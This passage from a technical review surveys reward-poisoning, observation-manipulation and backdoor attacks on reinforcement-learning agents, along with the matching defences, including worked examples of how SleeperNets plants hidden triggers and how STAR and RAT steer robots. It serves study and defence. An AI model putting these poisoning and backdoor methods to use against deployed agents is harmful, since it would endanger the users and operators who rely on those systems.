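| Mountain Car | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

The predictions were mostly accurate, but the attacker still reached the goal in 7 to 12 per cent of the versions classified as robust. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem describes the long run in exactly linear problems, and these experiments used finite runs and approximate features.

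The researchers also plotted the distance between the weights of the agent's neural network and those of the target policy's. If this distance reaches zero, the two policies are the same. A distance that stays above zero is weaker evidence that an attack has failed, because networks with different weights can behave alike.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues warn that their results may not guarantee anything about the original, non-linear environment. They are more optimistic in their conclusion, where they describe the test as predicting attacks in the original environments, although their experiments used the learned versions. The same task was robust in one training run and vulnerable in another, so resistance depends on the particular set of learned features. An authenticator could lose its resistance the next time its operator retrains the features.

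Another attack is designed for someone who doesn't know the environment. Under several conditions, including enough exploration of the relevant states, the total manipulation it needs grows roughly with T^(3/4), where T is the number of episodes, so 100 times as many episodes would need about 32 times as much manipulation. If the attack's own checks fail, this attack has no guarantee, but a different one might still work.

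### Reasoning backwards from the poisoned rewards

When the problem itself offers no protection, the agent's learning method has to account for false rewards. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) bases its defense on the assumption that an attacker who knows the whole environment makes the smallest change to the rewards that puts the target policy ahead of every other policy by a chosen margin. The agent computes its policy from the poisoned rewards and a correct description of how its actions lead from state to state.

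An attacker who changes rewards as little as possible leaves a trace, because the action the attacker favors ends up ahead by exactly the margin the attacker wanted. Suppose "ask for proof" really earns 0.6 and "let pass" earns 0.4, and the attacker wants "let pass" to win by 0.1. By Banihashem and colleagues' measure, the smallest change that achieves this lowers the first reward by 0.15 and raises the second by 0.15. The agent then sees 0.45 and 0.55, a gap of exactly 0.1.

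The agent can't tell how much the rewards were changed, so the true rewards could be 0.45 + α for asking for proof and 0.55 − α for letting people pass, for any α of 0 or more. If the agent asks for proof at least half the time, its true average is no lower than its average under the poisoned rewards, but if it asks less often, its true average falls without limit as α grows. Of the policies that ask at least half the time, the one that asks exactly half the time has the highest average under the poisoned rewards, 0.50. Its true average here is also 0.50, compared with 0.40 for the attacker's policy and 0.60 for the best policy.

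For larger problems, the defence does the same calculation, choosing the policy whose worst-case score is highest across all rewards consistent with the attack. It guarantees that the agent's true score is at least as high as its score under the poisoned rewards. A second guarantee, which compares the defended agent with an undefended one, holds only under a further condition on how the actions affect later states. If that condition fails, the defended agent does worse than the attacker's own policy under some true rewards.

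In a small environment with four states, the best policy scored 0.34, the attacker's policy scored −0.42, and the defended agent scored 0.03. (The paper's caption seems to swap the true and poisoned scores of the attacker's policy.) The defence thus prevented about 59 per cent of the drop in score that the attack would have caused.

The agent needs an upper limit on the attacker's margin, and setting it too low or too high harms the agent. In the two-action example, suppose the limit is 0.1 and the attacker chooses a margin of 0.2. The agent then considers the gap too large to be suspicious and adopts the attacker's policy, so the defence fails. The attacker only has to change each reward by 0.20 instead of 0.15, which is a third more.

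If the limit is high and nobody has attacked, the agent still treats honest rewards as possibly false. With true rewards of 0.45 and 0.55, it would ask half the time and earn 0.50 on average instead of 0.55. Choosing at random is also a poor compromise for an authenticator, because it would annoy the owner half the time and still admit a thief half the time.

Banihashem and colleagues also added random noise to the rewards. Noise added after the attack did more harm than noise added before it, because it distorted the exact margins the agent uses to recognise suspicious actions. A larger tolerance helped, but lowered performance when there was no noise. An attacker who knew about the defence could presumably add such noise too. The researchers leave adaptive attackers to future work.

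### Learners that expect some corruption

Another group of defences assumes nothing about the attacker's aim, only that total corruption is at most some amount C. The learner doesn't know C, but the upper bound on its loss grows with C. Learners such as UCB do badly under this kind of attack, because false rewards in the first few episodes can make them neglect a good action.

*Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first method for withstanding false feedback in problems with several steps. The method runs several learners in parallel, each designed to tolerate a different amount of corruption. The least cautious learn quickly from uncorrupted feedback, and the more cautious correct them if an attacker has misled them. Corrupted episodes may contain false transitions between states as well as false rewards.

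Their guarantee multiplies the normal loss by the number of corrupted episodes. *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Du and Jamieson, 2021) replaced this multiplication with an added term that grows with the square of C. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) then reduced the added term to C itself, matching the best rate any learner can achieve. Its method also runs several learners with different assumptions about C and chooses among them as evidence comes in.

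The table shows what these differences mean over a million episodes, with a maximum loss of 1 per episode. It leaves out constants and the size of the problem, so it shows how fast the guarantees weaken rather than actual losses. It also ignores small differences in how the papers measure C.

| Total corruption C | Lykouris and colleagues: (1 + C)√T + C² | Chen and colleagues: √T + C² | Wei and colleagues: √T + C |
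|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 111,000 | 11,000 | 1,100 |
| 1,000 | no guarantee | no guarantee | 2,000 |
| 100,000 | no guarantee | no guarantee | 101,000 |

When nobody attacks, all three guarantees return to roughly the normal rate despite the added protection, as the first row indicates. Constants and logarithmic factors could still matter in a small system. The method by Wei and colleagues is also efficient to compute for problems with a limited number of states. For larger problems with shared features, their only method that achieves the same rate is too slow for practical use, and their efficient method has a weaker guarantee.

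### Certificates for learning from records

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how much poisoning a trained agent can withstand when it learns only from old logs. They assume an attacker who can add, delete or change up to r records in any way. A record can be a single step or a trajectory (a whole recorded episode).

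The defence adds random noise during training, using techniques from differential privacy that limit how much a single record can influence the result. The researchers trained 50 policies this way and let them vote on each action. They used the votes and the amount of noise to calculate two kinds of certificate. One gives the number of records that can be poisoned without changing the action chosen in a particular state, and the other gives a minimum for the average total reward. Each certificate holds with a probability of at least 99.9 per cent.

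The table shows the average reward without an attack and the average number of poisoned trajectories a decision could tolerate, both for a training method called DQN. The datasets contained 976 trajectories of the Atari game Freeway and 3,648 of Breakout.

| Game | Noise | Reward without attack | Poisoned trajectories tolerated per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | none | 20.1 | no certificate |
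| Freeway | 1 | 16.9 | 32.6 |
| Freeway | 3 | 16.0 | 102.4 |
| Breakout | none | 385.4 | no certificate |
| Breakout | 1 | 366.6 | 3.2 |
| Breakout | 2 | 268.4 | 16.9 |

Adding more noise strengthens the certificates but lowers the agent's reward. The strongest setting reduced the reward by 20 per cent in Freeway and 30 per cent in Breakout. With C51, another training method, it reduced the reward in Breakout by 74 per cent. In the simulated robot task Half Cheetah, the reward fell from 96.5 to 83.4. Unlike the exploration methods above, this defence substantially reduces the reward even if nobody attacks.

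Liu and colleagues report that, with their method, an attacker could poison 7.17 per cent of the trajectories in Freeway, or about 70, without cutting the average reward by more than half. In Breakout the figure was 2.05 per cent, or about 75. An earlier method, COPA, tolerated only about 0.008 per cent in both games. The comparison exaggerates the progress, because COPA certifies the reward of particular trajectories and had to shorten them to keep the calculation manageable. Also, 0.008 per cent of these datasets is less than one trajectory. When the methods were compared more directly, on single decisions, the maximum number of poisoned trajectories the new method tolerated was about five times COPA's.

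A certificate for the average reward would be weak evidence of an authenticator's security. If one session in a thousand involves a thief, an agent could admit every thief and still earn nearly all of its reward from honest sessions. Certificates for single decisions would be more useful, because an operator could list the situations in which the agent asks for proof and check how many poisoned records would change each decision.

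### An attacker who doesn't stop

The last two defences assume that the attacker has a limited budget. This assumption fits an intruder whom the operator soon discovers, but a colleague, a partner or a compromised server may influence feedback for as long as the system runs.

Suppose an attacker corrupts 1 per cent of episodes indefinitely, so that C grows in proportion to T. Under the formula √T + C, the average loss is 2 per cent per episode after 10,000 episodes and 1.1 per cent after a million, and it never falls below 1 per cent. The agent is therefore no longer a no-regret learner, but the formula still limits its long-run average loss to roughly the share of episodes the attacker corrupts. The older formulas with C² guarantee nothing after 10,000 episodes.

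The full version of the newer guarantee is less reassuring because, for problems with a limited number of states, it multiplies C by the number of states and the number of actions, among other factors. With ten states and two actions, corruption in 1 per cent of episodes could therefore cause a loss of 20 per cent or more, and corruption in 5 per cent would leave no guarantee.

Guarantees are even harder to give against an attacker who sees each action before falsifying its reward. Wei and colleagues measure the corruption in each round by the largest change to the expected reward of any policy, including those the agent didn't choose. In the two-action example from the previous section, the attacker removed only 12 units of reward over 10,000 rounds but was prepared to remove 0.3 in every round, so the total corruption C is 3,000 by this measure. The agent can lose at most 2,000 in that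 example, so the guarantee places no useful limit on its loss.

Other methods do cover attackers who see the action first. According to the comparison in *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021), one such method for bandits raises the budget an attacker needs over T rounds from the order of log T to the order of √T. For a million rounds, that is an increase from about 14 to 1,000 units, before constants. The larger budget might deter an attacker with brief access, but a patient one can still reach it.

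Wang and colleagues attacked Robust Phase Elimination, a learner designed to withstand corruption. In problems that their test classified as attackable, the attack succeeded with a total change to the rewards that grows with T^(4/5), where T is the number of rounds, compared with T^(3/4) for an ordinary learner. In simulations with 30 actions and 10,000 rounds, the attack had to change the rewards more against the robust learner and made it choose the target action somewhat less often, but it still succeeded. The attack switches to a different pattern of false rewards after its first stage, so a detector that looks for sudden changes in the rewards might notice it, but the researchers didn't test this.

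When feedback may be false, no learning method can always identify the best action from the observed rewards alone. In one situation, for example, an attacker always lowers the reward for "ask for proof" from 0.6 to 0.3, while "let pass" earns 0.4. In another, there is no attacker, and the two actions truly earn 0.3 and 0.4. The agent sees the same rewards in both, so it must behave the same way. Always letting people pass loses 0.2 per round in the first situation, and always asking for proof loses 0.1 per round in the second. The best compromise is to ask two thirds of the time, which loses about 0.07 per round in either situation, however long the agent learns.

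Resistance that comes from the problem's structure has a similar limit, because it usually means only that the attacker must keep falsifying feedback. In the example by Wang and colleagues, an attacker could lower the target's own reward in every round, but this would give the operator many more chances to notice.

### Checking some of the feedback

The agent can tell the two situations apart only if it gets some feedback that the attacker can't alter. Rangi and colleagues studied bandit problems in which the learner can check the true reward in any round it chooses, but incurs a penalty each time. The attacker sees every action and reward and can falsify any feedback the learner doesn't check.

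One simple method checks every reward during an initial phase, until the learner is confident which action is best. The learner then always chooses that action and ignores further feedback, so later falsifications have no effect. The expected loss is of the same order as without an attack, however large the attacker's budget. A second method, Secure-UCB, spreads its checks over the whole learning process and has a similar guarantee.

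The number of checks grows with log T divided by the square of the gap between the actions. Ignoring constant factors, a gap of 0.2, as in the two-action example, requires about 230 checks in 10,000 rounds and 345 in a million. A gap of 0.02 requires a hundred times as many, so the learner would have to check all 10,000 rounds. Rangi and colleagues also proved that no learner can restore the normal loss with substantially fewer checks.

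The guarantee weakens if the operator limits the number of checks. Against an attacker who can falsify any amount of feedback, the loss then grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and halving it takes at least four times as many checks. For attackers who must act before they see the agent's choice, a third method, Secure-BARBAR, keeps the loss to the order of C or T/√B, whichever is smaller, where B is the number of checks. Checking 10,000 of a million rounds would limit the loss to the order of 1 per cent of the rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, even if the attacker falsified all the unchecked feedback.

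The learner can't know in advance whether anyone is attacking, so it has to make these checks either way. An authenticator would check the reward for "let pass" by finding out afterwards whether the person was the owner, for instance by asking for a PIN a few minutes later. A few hundred such requests spread over a long period would hardly bother anyone, but a new phone would need to make most of them in its first weeks.

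A check also helps only if the attacker can't pass it, and a partner may know the PIN. The simplest method stops learning after its initial phase, so it can't follow changes in the owner's habits. The operator would have to repeat that phase from time to time, and each repetition would add more checks.

Rangi and colleagues leave the extension from bandits to reinforcement learning open, but the idea suggests an improvement to Xiao and colleagues' authenticator for car networks, which learns of false acceptances only from outside reports that an attacker might block. If the system also inspected a random sample of accepted messages through a channel the attacker couldn't reach, it would no longer mistake missing reports for success. The sample would have to include messages from periods with few reports, since an attacker could be blocking them.

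## How are reinforcement-learning controllers misled by what they observe or are trained on?

A controller that steers a robot or a car depends on its sensors as well as its rewards, and an attacker can mislead it through the sensors even after it has stopped learning. Most controllers accept any reading that arrives over the expected channel and lies within the usual range. The channel and range therefore act as trust signals, because the system treats them as evidence that the sensor is reliable.

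A small false reading can have a large effect when the controller acts on it many times. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second and an attacker shifts its measured heading by 1 degree. If the controller relies on the heading alone, the car drifts sideways 35 centimetres every second. After five seconds it is 1.75 metres off course, about half the width of a lane. If the car also measures its position in the lane, and steers back by 1 degree for every 20 centimetres it is off centre, the drift stops at 20 centimetres. The damage depends on whether a reading the attacker hasn't changed corrects the error. The drift can also take a learned policy into situations that were rare in training, where its choices may be poor.

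All the experiments below ran in simulation or on stored data, and none involved an authenticator. An authenticator such as RLAuth observes categories like the network connection and the part of the day, so a forgery usually replaces one category with another instead of slightly changing a number. The results on small numerical changes would apply more directly to an authenticator that receives a similarity score or typing measurements.

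### The true state and the altered one

Researchers describe these attacks with a state-adversarial Markov decision process. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RAT*, use a version of it in which the attacker replaces the true state s with an altered state s̃ before the agent sees it:

action ~ π(· | s̃), where each reading in s̃ differs from the true one by at most ε

next state ~ P(· | s, action)

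The agent's policy π chooses an action based on the altered state, but the environment's next state follows from the true state, according to the transition rules P. The attacker can change any single reading by at most ε.

Since the agent's policy is fixed, the attacker can treat the agent as part of the environment. The attacker's action is to supply a false observation, and the agent's response leads to a new state. Finding the best attack is therefore also a reinforcement-learning problem, and the attacker can train a second agent to solve it.

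The reward for this second agent determines the kind of attack. If it is the negative of the victim's reward, the second agent learns to make the victim perform badly. If it rewards a particular behaviour, the second agent learns to steer the victim towards that behaviour. In an example from Bai and colleagues, an attack that only lowers a coin-collecting robot's reward keeps it away from the coins, while a steering attack can make it run into a bomb. A thief would also need to steer an authenticator, because one that performs badly by locking everybody out would lock out the thief too.

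### Making a walking robot fall

The simplest attacks on observations come from image recognition. In the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the attacker calculates whether raising or lowering each reading would alter the network's output more, then shifts every reading by ε in that direction. FGSM treats each moment separately. A large change in one action doesn't necessarily reduce the agent's reward much, because the agent may recover a moment later.

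Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed that it matters which readings an attacker alters. In their simulation, a four-wheeled robot had to drive past several hazards to reach a goal. When they spread the changes evenly over all its readings, the robot strayed slightly but still arrived. When they concentrated the same total change on the readings for what was ahead, the robot ran into hazards and never reached the goal.

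Their attack, STAR, takes the direction of each change from the gradient, as FGSM does, but a second network identifies which readings matter most in the current state and assigns them larger changes. The attacker trains that network by reinforcement learning to minimise the victim's total reward over time. The attack is white-box because the attacker needs the victim's full network to calculate the gradients.

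Zhang and colleagues tested STAR on two simulated four-legged robots, Aliengo and ANYmal. Each controller received 34 readings, including joint angles and speeds, and set the positions of 12 joints 100 times a second. Its reward increased with forward speed and decreased with motor effort. The limit ε was 0.025 for Aliengo and 0.1 for ANYmal. The readings have different units, from metres to radians per second, so neither limit translates directly into a real sensor's error.

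| Attack | Aliengo: reward lost | ANYmal: reward lost |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| FGSM | 13.0% | 17.0% |
| DI²-FGSM, the best older attack | 28.4% | 31.5% |
| STAR | 33.9% | 37.4% |

The paper itself gives ANYmal's loss of reward under STAR as 45.4 per cent, but that figure divides ANYmal's loss by Aliengo's normal reward. The table divides it by ANYmal's own normal reward. STAR also slowed ANYmal by 23 per cent, from 3.97 to 3.05 metres per second.

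Random noise within the same limits had almost no effect, so a controller that copes well with noisy sensors may still be easy to attack. STAR's advantage over the best older attack is much smaller, about 6 percentage points for each robot.

Zhang and colleagues define the fall rate as falls divided by control steps. Under attack, ANYmal's rate rose from one fall in 4,000 steps to one in 134, or one every 1.3 seconds, and Aliengo's rose from one in 216 to one in 70. If the definition is right, Aliengo fell about every two seconds even without an attack, which would make it a poor test of how well a sound controller resists one.

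The paper also presents two theorems as necessary and sufficient conditions for a successful attack. As printed, they provide little support for the design, so the case for STAR depends on its experiments. Both theorems use the sum, over all actions, of the difference between the action's probability with and without the attack. This sum is always zero because the probabilities add up to 1 in both cases. The necessary condition therefore always holds, and the sufficient condition holds only if the attack changes nothing.

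To use STAR on a real robot, an attacker would also have to know the network, calculate its gradients 100 times a second and rewrite the readings before the controller received them. An attacker with that much access might find it easier to send commands straight to the motors.

### Steering an agent towards a chosen behaviour

RAT, an earlier attack published in December 2024, has the more specific aim of steering an agent towards behaviour the attacker chooses. Writing a reward formula for that behaviour can be difficult, so RAT learns a reward function from comparisons. A judge sees two short recordings of behaviour and picks the one closer to the goal, and RAT fits the reward function to these choices. It then uses that function to train an "intention policy", which performs the desired behaviour itself.

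RAT trains the attacking network to alter the victim's observations so that the victim's action probabilities match the intention policy's as closely as possible. A third component gives more weight to the states that matter most for success. RAT doesn't require the victim's reward function, but the attacker appears to need a copy of the victim's network to work out how changing an observation affects the victim's actions.

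Bai and colleagues attacked simulated robot arms that had learned to lock and unlock doors and to open and close drawers, windows and taps. In one set of tests, they tried to make the arm take an object to the wrong place, and in the other, to make it do the opposite of its task, such as closing a window it should have opened. The limit ε was 0.1. The table gives success rates averaged over eight tasks.

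| Attack | Wrong place | Opposite task |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 0% | 1% |
| PA-AD, given the true reward for the attacker's goal | 1% | 23% |
| SA-RL, given the true reward for the attacker's goal | 63% | 24% |
| RAT | 85% | 91% |

RAT's success rates for individual tasks ranged from 72.5 to 99 per cent, though SA-RL did better than RAT in two of the 16 tests. In four tests, removing RAT's intention policy (the teacher) cut its success rate from 81–99 per cent to 0–22 per cent. Removing the weighting of states had a much smaller effect, and in one test the attack did slightly better without it.

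The judge in these tests was a program that always chose the recording with the higher true reward, although Bai and colleagues describe the comparisons as human preferences. It made between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons per task. Human judges would make mistakes and take much longer, so it remains uncertain how much effort it would take to describe a new behaviour to RAT.

Bai and colleagues also attacked two published Decision Transformers that control simulated walking robots. A Decision Transformer learns from recordings and predicts the next action much as a language model predicts the next word. Under attack, one robot ran backwards and the other stood on one leg. The evidence for these attacks is pictures and videos, without success rates.

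### Learning the agent's policy from outside

STAR and RAT attack policies that no longer change. *An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits* (Telikani and Gandomi, 2026) attacks agents that are still learning, without access to their networks. These agents face contextual bandit problems, in which the agent sees a description of the situation, called the context, before each choice, and its choice doesn't affect the next situation. Recommendation systems often work this way.

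The attacker in this study, called AdvBandit, sits between the environment and the agent. It sees the true contexts and the agent's choices, but not the rewards or the agent's parameters. It can alter a context before the agent receives it, with fixed limits on the size of each change and the number of attacks.

AdvBandit observes the agent's contexts and choices, then uses inverse reinforcement learning to estimate a reward function that would explain them. This estimate serves as a stand-in for the agent, which AdvBandit uses to calculate the effect of a false context. Because the real agent keeps learning, AdvBandit retrains the stand-in at regular intervals on recent choices.

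AdvBandit also decides when to attack. For each context, it estimates how likely an attack is to succeed, how much worse the wrong choice would be for the agent, and how likely the change is to escape notice. It attacks only if the lowest of these three estimates, after weighting, exceeds a threshold. It then sets the balance between forcing the wrong choice, keeping the context statistically normal, and avoiding sudden changes between successive attacks. It treats setting this balance as a separate bandit problem and learns from experience which settings work.

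Telikani and Gandomi ran the attack on three stored datasets. On the one from the review site Yelp, it succeeded in 78.8 per cent of attempts against NeuralUCB and 76.6 per cent against NeuralLinUCB, two agents without special protection. Against NeuralTS, which chooses partly at random, it succeeded in 66.0 per cent. The rate was lower against two learners designed to withstand corrupted data, at 58.2 per cent for RobustBandit and 53.4 per cent for R-NeuralUCB. AdvBandit adapted to these two learners by putting more weight on keeping its changes inconspicuous.

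The attack may also have done lasting damage. In the standard test of 5,000 rounds and 200 attacks, the victim's regret, its total loss compared with always making the best choice, reached 673. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, as the paper's theory assumes, the attacked rounds account for at most 200 of that, and the rest came from rounds without attacks. Some of that remainder is normal while an agent learns, but some may have arisen because the victim had trained on false contexts, which would make the attack both evasion and poisoning.

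The paper's theoretical guarantee is less convincing. It relies on an "attackability margin":

margin = reward gap − 2 × L × ε

Here L is the most the true reward can change per unit of change in the context. A positive margin appears to mean that the attacker cannot close the gap, although Telikani and Gandomi interpret it as a sign that the attacker can. Suppose the best action is worth 0.3 more than the attacker's target, L is 1 and ε is 0.1. The attacker can make the best action look worse by 0.1 and the target look better by 0.1. That leaves a gap of 0.1, so an agent with accurate estimates would still choose the best action. The attacks in the experiments may have succeeded because the gaps were small, or because the agents' estimates were more sensitive to small changes in the context than the true rewards were.

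An attacker in this position on a phone or a login server could observe each input and the agent's decision, then alter later inputs before they reach the agent. The attacker would need malicious software on the device or control of the connection, but would not need to know the algorithm. The application to authenticators is an inference from the access the attacker is assumed to have.

### Poisoned records

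Many controllers learn from logs how the world responds to their actions. False records in those logs distort every decision based on them, so an attacker who can reach the training data doesn't have to interfere with the sensors later.

Suppose a car's controller estimates its braking power from 100 logged emergency stops, all with a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared. An attacker changes ten of the records to 16. The average rises to 8.8, so the controller calculates that it can stop from 20 metres per second within 22.7 metres, when it needs 25. It will start braking 2.3 metres too late whenever it stops from that speed, although its sensors work perfectly and its rewards are correct.

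In this example, using the median instead of the average would remove the error, because 90 of the 100 records are still true. Real controllers learn relationships among many variables, and robust estimates of those relationships are harder to compute. Certified training, such as the voting method by Liu, Cullen and colleagues, limits the influence of a given number of false records but lowers performance.

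### Hidden triggers

Huang and colleagues divide the life of a reinforcement-learning system into training, testing, and use once the policy performs well enough. Testing would probably catch poisoning that always makes a car brake late, but it can miss a backdoor, because the agent behaves normally until it observes the trigger, such as a small pattern in a camera image.

Earlier backdoor attacks on reinforcement-learning agents added the trigger to some training observations and then gave a fixed reward, for example +1 for the attacker's chosen action and −1 for any other. In *SleeperNets* (2024), Rathbun, Amato and Oprea proved that a fixed reward can fail in two ways. If another action leads to high enough rewards later, the agent will prefer it despite the penalty. The agent may also take a longer route through triggered states to collect the bonus more often, which worsens its normal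 performance and makes the attack easier to notice.

SleeperNets instead adapts each false reward to what happens afterwards. In its theoretical form, the reward in a triggered state is

false reward = (1 for the chosen action, 0 for any other) − γ × value of the next state

Subtracting the discounted value of the next state from the false reward cancels the effect of future rewards on the agent's choice. Suppose γ is 0.9, and braking leads to a state worth 10 while accelerating leads to a crash worth −20. If the attacker wants the car to accelerate, the false reward is 1 + 18 = 19 for accelerating and 0 − 9 = −9 for braking. Adding the discounted future values gives a total of 1 for accelerating and 0 for braking, so the agent learns to accelerate whenever it observes the trigger, whatever the consequences. The attacker also corrects the reward one step earlier to keep the false rewards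 from affecting decisions in normal states.

The attacker calculates these rewards after an episode ends, estimating the value of each state from the rewards that followed it, and alters the episode's record before the agent trains on it. Rathbun and colleagues tested the attack in six simulated environments and compared it with restricted versions of two earlier attacks, TrojDRL and BadRL. The first three columns of figures show how often the agent chose the attacker's action when it observed the trigger.

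| Environment | SleeperNets | TrojDRL | BadRL | Normal performance kept under SleeperNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging on a motorway | 100% | 57.2% | 0.2% | 99.0% |
| Driving past hazards | 100% | 86.7% | 70.6% | 96.5% |
| Trading Bitcoin | 100% | 97.5% | 38.8% | 100% |
| Car racing | 100% | 73.0% | 44.1% | 97.0% |
| Breakout (video game) | 100% | 99.8% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Qbert (video game) | 100% | 98.4% | 47.2% | 100% |

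The TrojDRL version couldn't alter the agent's actions during training, and the BadRL version used a handmade trigger instead of an optimised one, so the original attacks might have done better. Each figure is an average over three training runs. Normal performance varied considerably between runs, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points on the task of driving past hazards.

SleeperNets altered very few observations, with a final rate of 0.0006 per cent, or six in a million, in the Bitcoin task. Such a low rate makes the attack hard to find by inspecting samples of the data, but the attacker still needs control of the training process to read whole episodes and change their rewards. Rathbun and colleagues defend the assumption that an attacker could have this control by citing 5,175 data breaches in a 2024 report by the telecommunications company Verizon. Few of those breaches are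 likely to have given anyone control over an agent's training.

The trigger attack by Lahrech, Bennis and colleagues on behavioural authenticators, described earlier, was much less reliable than SleeperNets. Their attacker could only insert labelled samples, whereas a SleeperNets attacker also controls the rewards and can keep poisoning until the trigger works. Rathbun and colleagues point out that an agent trained on a fixed dataset would be easier to attack, since the attacker would only need to alter the data, but they didn't test this. They also added the trigger directly to the numbers the agent received, so their results don't show whether a physical object in front of a camera would have the same effect.

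If normal rewards in the braking example lie between −1 and 1, the false rewards of 19 and −9 stand out. Rathbun and colleagues acknowledge that a victim who looks for unusual rewards might detect the attack, and they recommend isolating training systems and auditing finished agents.

### Filtering rewards in a wireless network

Tashman and Cherkaoui (2026), in *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS*, propose such a filter for a controller in a radio network. Their simulated network serves devices that may use a licensed frequency band as long as they don't interfere with its owners. The direct path is too obstructed to use, so the signals reflect off a panel of small elements on a building. A reinforcement-learning agent sets the directions of the transmission and reflections to maximize the data rate. The panel also amplifies the signal when it has collected enough energy from a nearby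 power source.

An attacker who falsifies the agent's rewards could make it choose poor settings or disturb the band's owners. The defence clips each reward to a permitted range and uses the rewards' mean and variance to filter out unusual ones. Both steps need little computation, so the controller can run them in real time. Tashman and Cherkaoui report that the defence maintained the devices' performance under attack in their simulations.

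Clipping rewards to between −1 and 1 would defeat the backdoor in the braking example. The total for accelerating would be 1 − 18 = −17 and the total for braking would be −1 + 9 = 8, so the agent would keep braking. Clipping would protect less well when the attacker's action has only minor consequences, because a small false reward is then enough to make the agent choose it.

More modest falsifications could also pass both steps. Suppose normal rewards average 5 with a standard deviation of 1, and the filter discards anything more than three standard deviations from the mean. The filter easily catches a reward of −5. But if the best setting earns 6 and the second best earns 5, an attacker who reports 4 for the best setting stays well within the normal range and still reverses the agent's preference. If the attacker has been active from the start, the false rewards also affect the mean and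 variance the filter uses. The filter can also discard true rewards when the agent most needs to learn from them, such as when a new obstacle reduces the data rate to 1. These limits follow from the arithmetic of such filters, not from the published tests.

### Making the policy less sensitive

Reward filters don't help against false observations. One defence, policy regularisation, trains the agent to act similarly in similar states by adding a penalty to its training objective:

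objective = ordinary loss + κ × largest difference between π(· | s) and π(· | s̃)

The largest difference is taken over all altered states s̃ within the limit ε, and κ sets the weight of the penalty. According to Bai and colleagues, methods of this kind have achieved certified performance in video games. But the penalty applies whether the difference between two states is real or false. If ε is 10 centimetres, the agent learns to treat an obstacle at 95 centimetres much like one at 105, even when the difference matters.

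Related methods calculate the lowest value each action could have if the observation is wrong by up to ε. In a self-driving car, for example, driving on might have an estimated value of 4, with a possible range of −2 to 5, and braking a value of 2, with a range of 1 to 3. An ordinary agent would drive on because 4 is the higher estimate, but a cautious agent would brake because the lowest value for braking is 1, compared with −2 for driving on. With a large ε, the cautious agent would brake constantly.

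Another approach is to train the agent against an attacker. In ATLA, the developer alternates between training the agent and training an adversary that alters the agent's observations. PA-ATLA uses a stronger adversary. WocaR estimates the worst-case reward directly, so it needs no adversary. Bai and colleagues built two versions, RAT-ATLA and RAT-WocaR, and attacked agents from four of these methods with RAT, PA-AD and SA-RL. The table gives the average reward over the three attacks, recalculated from the individual results because some of the published averages don't match them.

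| Task | ATLA | PA-ATLA | RAT-ATLA | RAT-WocaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock a door | 560 | 497 | 668 | 607 |
| Unlock a door | 385 | 392 | 615 | 559 |
| Open a tap | 543 | 466 | 466 | 1,541 |
| Close a tap | 825 | 579 | 947 | 2,052 |

The new methods usually did better, but the comparison omits the agents' rewards without an attack, so readers can't tell how much of its normal performance each agent kept. Bai and colleagues also conclude that RAT is a stronger attack on defended agents, but it left the agent with the lowest reward in only 5 of 16 cases. Reward is a poor measure of an attack meant to steer behaviour, and the table of defended agents doesn't show how often RAT produced the intended behaviour.

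Training against an adversary prepares the agent mainly for attacks like that adversary's. Rivas and Piplai's retrained intrusion detector had a similar limitation.

### Checking the readings themselves

A controller can also try to remove false readings before its policy uses them. The simplest method is smoothing, which averages several readings. Averaging four readings halves independent random errors but leaves a constant false offset unchanged. It also delays the controller's response. At 100 readings a second, an average of the last ten describes the world as it was about a twentieth of a second ago. Another form of smoothing adds random noise to many copies of one observation and combines the resulting actions. The noise must be at least about as large as the attacker's change to hide it, and noise that large also hides real details.

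Redundant sensors are more useful against an attacker who can reach only some of them. With three sensors for the same quantity, the controller can use the middle value, and an attacker who forges one sensor's signal or manipulates the sensor itself can't move the result outside the range of the other two. The attacks in STAR and RAT would bypass this protection because they alter the complete observation after any comparison of sensors, just before it reaches the policy. Redundancy therefore doesn't protect against malicious software on the controller.

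A physical model can reveal readings that contradict each other. For example, ANYmal's controller receives both the angle and the speed of each joint. If the limit of 0.1 applies to angles in radians, an attack could change a false offset from −0.1 to +0.1 between two readings taken a hundredth of a second apart. The joint would then seem to turn by 0.2 radians in that time, which implies a speed of 20 radians per second. The controller can compare this with the measured speed.

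An attacker who knows about this check can change the offset slowly. If the check allows a discrepancy of 0.001 radians per step, the offset can still grow to 0.1 radians within a second. AdvBandit already penalises sudden changes between its attacks, and the attacker could train STAR with a similar penalty. Adding up the discrepancies over time has the same drawback as for user profiles, because a real sensor that slowly loses its calibration would also set off the alarm.

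The controller must also decide what to do after it rejects a reading. If it stops, an attacker can halt the robot by sending obviously false data. If it continues with an estimate, the attacker may be able to keep it from using its sensors for as long as the interference lasts. Huang and colleagues noted in 2021 that researchers had mostly studied false values and paid little attention to attacks that block an agent's signals. For slow drift, occasionally checking the sensor against a fixed reference would help more than a stricter threshold. A robot could, for example, move each joint to its mechanical stop, where the true angle is known, and compare that angle with the sensor's reading.

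## How can the resistance of a deployed system be tested?

Checking a sensor against a fixed reference tests only one part of a system. To learn whether an attacker can change what the whole system trusts, an operator has to attack a copy of it while the copy keeps learning. None of the studies described so far did this from start to finish with a reinforcement-learning authenticator. The procedure below therefore combines methods from tests on related learners with ordinary statistics.

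### An assessment in five steps

The operator first lists everything the system learns from and everyone who could influence it. For a company login system whose agent decides when to ask for a second proof of identity, the list might look like this:

| What the system learns from | Who could influence it |
|---|---|
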